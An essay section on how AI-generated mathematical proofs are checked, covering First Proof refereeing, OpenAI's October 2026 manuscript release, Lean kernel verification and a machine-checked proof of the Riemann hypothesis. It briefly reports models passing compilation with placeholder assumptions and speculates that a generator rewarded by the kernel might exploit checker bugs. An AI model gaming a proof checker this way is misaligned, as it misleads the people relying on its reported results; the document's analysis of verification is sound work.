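Somebody had already solved each First Proof problem, which gave the referees an advantage they would not have with new research. *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, by Armstrong, Kempe and Munos, who entered the February batch, describes each proof as sitting privately in a drawer. According to the mathematicians who contributed the June problems, one took three or four hours to solve, another took four to five weeks, and a problem about lattices took two mathematicians four to five months of serious effort. (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved that last one for $11, and three referees found the proof complete.) First Proof gets these solutions almost free because the mathematicians wanted them anyway. A developer who had to commission them would pay far more than the refereeing costs.

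With the author's solution, referees know whether the statement is true. Momus twice tried to prove the opposite of the right answer, and the referees could reject both attempts without checking every step. The solution also shows which part of the problem is hard, so a referee knows which paragraph to distrust. The author knows who else is qualified to judge, and helped the editors decide which solutions needed a third reader.

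Even with a known solution, referees still have to check the AI's proof themselves. ProofCouncil's proof about random processes took a different route from the human one and reached a stronger intermediate result, so comparing the two line by line would have been useless. The referees had to follow the new argument itself, and all three rated it essentially flawless. Experts can evidently judge a proof that doesn't resemble anything they have been given. Journal referees do this routinely, but they often take months. I would therefore expect refereeing without a known solution to be slower and less certain, but still possible.

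Suitable problems will also become scarcer. They need a short unpublished proof and must be too hard for a model to solve easily. The organisers first tried the June candidates on several models and dropped two because their answers followed quickly from published work. By October, at least one system had solved each of the ten problems. If the project moves to harder problems, fewer people will have solved them, and their proofs are likely to be longer.

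Replacing the referees with a model brings back the problem of shared blind spots. Jiang and colleagues' harness recorded full solutions to nine of the ten June problems, including three that none of the four refereed systems had passed. But the harness's own verifier judged those solutions, so it is unclear whether the harness did better than those systems or was only marked more leniently. In a variant of the harness, the AI workers reviewed their own intermediate claims and rejected three of 831. A fresh verifier then checked 206 of the claims they had accepted and rejected 20, which reduced the variant's solved problems from seven to six. The 206 were not a random sample, so the true rate across all the accepted claims could be higher or lower than one in ten.

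Far more AI proofs already need checking than First Proof's methods can handle. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October, and that within days three were withdrawn over a sign error and 14 were revised. Refereeing them all at the June rate would take nearly 9,000 hours, or 18 to 19 meetings of thirty experts, even if every manuscript fitted into 12 pages and had a known solution to compare it with.

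*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) avoids referees by accepting only proofs checked in Lean. It contains 68 problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, or about two, and the other four models tested solved none.

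## Machine-checked proofs: OpenAI's 372 results and the Riemann hypothesis

FrontierMath Erdős doesn't need referees because Lean, a programming language for mathematics, checks its proofs. A person or a model writes the theorem as a short piece of code and the proof as more code. A small program called the kernel checks every step of the proof. Somebody still has to read the theorem, but nobody has to read the proof or write a rationale about it.

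### How the kernel works

The steps are much smaller than in an ordinary proof. Suppose an author has proved that every multiple of 4 is even and that some number n is a multiple of 4, and concludes that n is even. The kernel checks that the second result matches the premise of the first, then accepts the conclusion. If the author had shown only that n is a multiple of 3, the premise wouldn't match and the kernel would reject the proof.

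In Lean, an author can't skip the hard part of a proof by appealing to "standard arguments", as some First Proof solutions did. They also can't invent a source, because citing a theorem means naming the code that proves it. Most authors draw on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that this makes a model's proof believable even if the model worked unsupervised, because readers have to trust only the checker, which its developers keep small so that people can audit it.

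One well-known shortcut is a placeholder that tells Lean to assume a result without proof. It is useful in drafts, but code containing it still compiles. An audit cited in the same survey rejected 19 of one model's 44 compiled proofs because they used the placeholder. It is easy to catch, because Lean can list every assumption behind a theorem.

The kernel checks that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem is the one somebody meant to prove. In Tim's cable problem, a person who overlooks the word "each" would write his saving as 60 − (10 + 0.8 × 10). Lean would correctly confirm that this equals 42, but Tim saves 34 dollars.

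Until recently, translating a proof into Lean or a similar language took far longer than refereeing it. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) gives the example of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, and after years of work the referees reportedly said they were 99% certain of it. Hales started a formal version in 2003 and finished it in 2014. Models have changed this quickly. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a May 2026 Meta paper that claimed to formalise 26 textbooks was full of errors. In September, Anthropic's agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, writing some 13 million lines, and by November the company could do it in 30 hours.

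### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which the paper puts very roughly at $100 to $1,000. That fits OpenAI's own figure of about $2,000 in total for the tokens needed to find the solutions for ten earlier results, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

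Those prices exclude failed attempts. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent between $400,000 and $4 million on all 4,000, or about $1,100 to $10,800 for each problem that gave it a result to publish.

Sources disagree on how many of the results Lean has checked. Leech and colleagues say that 42% come with a complete Lean proof. That figure probably comes from dividing the 300 main results OpenAI said it had formalised by the 719 manuscripts left after withdrawals. Both numbers appear in Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Verge. Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third, and others count 162 papers, which would be 22% of the manuscripts. On any count, more than half of the release had no machine check, and OpenAI warns in its repository that unchecked results may contain errors.

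Some did, including the three with the sign error, which OpenAI withdrew a day later (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains the error. In one paper, a quantity should have been −1 by the paper's own convention, but the model used +1. With the right sign, a count that should have been zero wasn't, so a theorem that the proof relied on no longer applied. The other two manuscripts used the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics. These 17 are only the ones found in about a day, so we can infer little about the error rate from them.

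Errors can spread through the release because its papers depend on each other. One 62-page proof concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the release.

A different worry about the machine-checked results is that their formal statements may not match the original problems. Nobody had confirmed the match when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release. A month later Kevin Buzzard, a specialist in formal proof at Imperial College London, noted that many of the results had still not gone through the tests he recommended.

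A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the accompanying manuscript is correct. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's earlier result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The paper showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. A developer who labelled the written proof "correct" because the Lean proof passed could be training a verifier to approve a faulty argument.

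### Paying people to read

On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026), an American charity that funds mathematics research, announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians deal with AI. The total includes resources as well as money. OpenAI pledged $5 million of this, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026).

Dividing $5 million among 719 manuscripts gives about $6,950 each. The mathematics blogger theHigherGeometer (2026) did the same calculation and estimated that this would pay for about seven days of an expert consultant's time. The $5 million comes to $13,400 per problem, which is 13 to 134 times the estimated computing cost of a successful result. Including the cost of failed attempts lowers the ratio to between 1.2 and 12.

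Whether $6,950 would be enough depends on the paper's length. At $100 an hour, it pays for about 70 hours of refereeing. First Proof's June referees spent a combined total of roughly 12 hours on each solution of up to 12 pages. But one of OpenAI's most important papers, which shows that a large region contains no zeros of the Riemann zeta function, is 199 pages long. At the June pace of 24 minutes a page, each referee would need 80 hours, and two or three referees would cost about $20,000.

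The foundation will award the money through proposals for workshops, conferences and other activities, not as a fee for refereeing. Part of it will therefore go to understanding and extending results instead of checking them. OpenAI and Anthropic will also supply tools and computing. Not everyone welcomed the funding. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," the Association for Human Mathematics told Euronews in *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026).

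### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function extends the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to every complex number s except 1. The values of s where it equals zero determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. It has zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the other zeros have real part 1/2.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It also covers a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. The work took months of repeated, expert-guided attempts, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

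Alpöge posted a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files instead of publishing a paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At the pace of First Proof's referees, one person would need 100,000 hours to read that much, or 50 years of full-time work.

Eight days earlier, Buzzard had set out four questions to ask about any such release. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? On the day of the release, Sutherland (2026) published his test results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

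| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| List the assumptions behind the five main theorems | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Replay every file through Lean's kernel | No rejections |
| Check the whole proof with nanoda, an independent kernel | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| Check it with con-leche, another independent kernel | Accepted in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
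| Check every file with lean4lean, a third | Accepted, after five files needed a higher limit on computing steps |
| Compare the theorems with a separate file of statements | All five match |

Rubinstein independently ran four of these tests at the University of Waterloo and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). By the following afternoon, dozens of people had compiled the code, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that both the statement and the proof are correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

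The independent checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof, a 62-gigabyte file of plain data, so a malicious instruction hidden in the original code could not have run during their checks. Anyone whose computer has about 100 gigabytes of memory can download the file and repeat the tests, so sceptics don't have to trust Sutherland or Rubinstein.

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a rewrite that proves the same five theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code (112,827 lines in all, by Fukui's count) and is roughly 150 times shorter than the original. Rubinstein ran it through six kernels in five hours, and all six accepted it.

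### What a person still has to read

The statements of the five theorems take up about twenty lines. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause and shows what would happen if each clause were removed. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis is that every complex number where zeta equals 0 has real part 1/2, unless it is 1 or a negative even number.

Without the clause about negative even numbers, the statement is false, because zeta is zero at −2. The clause about 1 concerns an artificial value. Zeta has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's definition produces one there, about −0.977. David Loeffler's first formal version of the hypothesis left this case out, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the artificial value had been 0, his statement would have been false for a reason unrelated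 to prime numbers.

A slip like that is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement and the failure would eventually draw attention. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If a stray condition limited the statement to real values of s, it would be true but nearly worthless, because the only real zeros are the negative even numbers. The kernel would accept a proof of it, and of the tests in the table, only the comparison of statements would catch the error.

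DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, regard this as the first of three fatal weaknesses in machine-checked mathematics. Their example is Euler's formula that corners minus edges plus faces equals 2 for solids with flat faces. Euler's argument worked for the solids he had in mind, but a picture frame gives 0 and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians needed another hundred years to find the right definition. A kernel would not have helped, because the problem was what "solid" meant. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues more generally that formal checking relates formal objects to each other, while mathematicians learn what a question means from papers, seminars and examples.

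The objection applies much more strongly to OpenAI's release than to the Riemann proof. Experts in number theory had examined Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis before anyone proved it, and Alpöge used that statement unchanged. OpenAI's 372 problems come from seventeen branches of mathematics, and many may need new definitions, which somebody has to compare with the literature. Checking definitions is still much less work than refereeing a proof. Someone who knows the field can compare twenty lines with a textbook in an afternoon, though a problem with hundreds of lines of new definitions could take days.

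DeMillo and Lipton went further and predicted that for truly interesting theorems, the definitions would never settle and formal provers would always report failure. Writing in November 2026 about the October release, they discuss the Riemann hypothesis only as a conjecture. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a clear counterexample to their prediction.

### Who checks the checker

Their second objection is that the kernel is also software written by people. In the summer of 2026, AI tools found a number of bugs in Lean. DeMillo and Lipton report that the kernel accepted invalid proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about repeatedly halving or tripling numbers. Nanoda, the independent checker, accepted them too. So different kernels can miss the same errors, just as different AI judges do. A false result in a shared library could also let authors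 prove anything, because any statement follows from a contradiction.

Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more checkers, of which there are now 36. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker with a mathematical proof that it can never accept a proof of a false statement. This guarantee is stronger than agreement between checkers, because it doesn't depend on the checkers having different bugs. The proof covers Lean's logic as well as the program. It assumes standard set theory, and con-leche still needs a compiler and a processor that work properly, so people have to trust less than before, but they still have to trust these.

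A model under pressure to produce a proof might look for such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner says he has not yet seen an AI agent try this unless somebody asked it to. But the 19 proofs with placeholders show that models do take easier shortcuts, and rewarding a generator for passing the kernel gives it an incentive to find harder ones.

DeMillo and Lipton are wrong that anyone who accepts a machine-checked proof must also trust the model's hidden reasoning. The kernel tests the finished proof the same way whoever wrote it, even if a model reached it by guessing. Contaminated libraries are also less of a concern for the Riemann proof than they might seem, because in Rubinstein's test nanoda checked all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the result depends on instead of relying on earlier approvals.

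### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

DeMillo and Lipton's third objection is the hardest to answer. They ask what use a proof is if nobody can read it, even when the statement is right and the kernel is sound. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis had argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising, simplifying and reusing its proof. On this view, a proof is valuable because other people can borrow its methods. A machine-checked proof that nobody can read transmits a single bit of information, "verified" or "not verified", and in their opinion doesn't function as a proof at all.

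The Riemann proof fits their description well. Alpöge wrote in his note that he had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics surrounding the argument. The best guide so far is Rubinstein's draft, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems. It had 164 pages on 21 November and 265 the next day. The draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. A reader of the guide can see roughly how the argument is built but has to trust the Lean code for the rest.

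Fukui replies that the social process has moved, not disappeared. Once people agree on a statement, a kernel can check whether a proof establishes it, but human judgement is still needed to choose the statement and to understand why it is true. Fukui, a psychiatrist, learned this from his own failure. He submitted a long proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer declined to look for the error, since such proofs nearly always contain one that is hard to find, and suggested that he try Lean. When he did, he had to state separately a claim that his manuscript had passed over, and he saw that he had no proof of it.

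In that case Lean gave more than a pass-or-fail result. It also located the gap, which is the most laborious part of a rationale, and the author had to do the work instead of a referee.

A machine-checked proof is also easier to improve than an ordinary one. Shortening an ordinary proof can introduce a mistake, so a specialist has to read every new version. Sernau and colleagues discarded more than 99% of Alpöge's code, and the kernel confirmed that the rest still proved the same theorems. Unreadable proofs may therefore be a starting point for readable ones, though 76,000 lines are still far from an explanation.

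Even knowing only whether a proof is correct can be useful. Mathematicians have proved many results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those results now hold without that assumption. DeMillo and Lipton anticipated this point, replying that nobody goes through the literature removing such assumptions and that the interesting ideas in those papers were valuable anyway. That is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but a developer who wants to reward a generator for correct proofs needs only the verdict, whether or not anybody understands the proof.

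*Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) argues that mathematicians should openly debate such purposes. Solving a hard problem used to settle most questions about what was worth doing, but now that machines can produce valid proofs at scale, people have to decide what they value. Braverman doesn't refute DeMillo and Lipton, but treats understanding as one of several goals a community can choose rather than as part of the definition of a proof.

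### AI review of ordinary papers

Most mathematicians still write in prose, and models have become useful for checking that too. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger describes an experiment in which GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from research papers on a public archive and searched for counterexamples. A further step verified each counterexample and rated how serious it was.

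| Worst problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |
| Minor: a simple repair is enough | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Edge case: the intention is clear but the wording has a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| None | 35.7% | 60.6% |

The most recent figure for major errors represents just two papers. If the rate had stayed the same, a result that low would come up only about 2% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. Gehrunger thinks the likely reason is that authors now run such a check themselves before posting. He also suggests that the check may be missing more errors, because more of the recent papers are partly written by AI and a model may be worse at spotting errors in arguments like its own.

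Both explanations make the falling rate hard to interpret. If authors and reviewers use similar models, the errors that survive are the ones those models can't detect. A search for counterexamples also misses faulty proofs of true theorems, since a true theorem has no counterexample.

Still, a counterexample is a nearly ideal critique, because a person can often confirm it with a short calculation. Models can also read much faster than experts. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI, and another mathematician had been reading it for months. According to Torres, several people used AI models to find problems in the draft and reported them in about eight hours.

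Formalisation also finds errors in published work. The company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 mistakes in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Refereed proofs were evidently never as reliable as Lean proofs, though in this case the experts' overall conclusion held.

### Problems without a formal statement

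Lean works only where someone can write down exactly what counts as success. That includes most of pure mathematics and some software, such as a sorting program that must return the same items in sorted order. Even then, a proof about a program doesn't guarantee that the machine running it works correctly or that the program does what its users wanted.

The range is narrower still if checking has to take little labour. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a collection of unsolved problems, accepts only problems whose solutions a program can recognise, because judging ordinary papers is laborious and even people make mistakes. Its first set leans towards combinatorics and number theory, where its organisers found most of the suitable problems.

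Many tasks that developers want models to do have no such statement. A formal rule could catch a computer agent saving a file in the wrong folder, but only if somebody had thought to specify the folder. For the research proposals in *TASTE*, anyone formally defining the better proposal would first have to settle the experts' disagreements.
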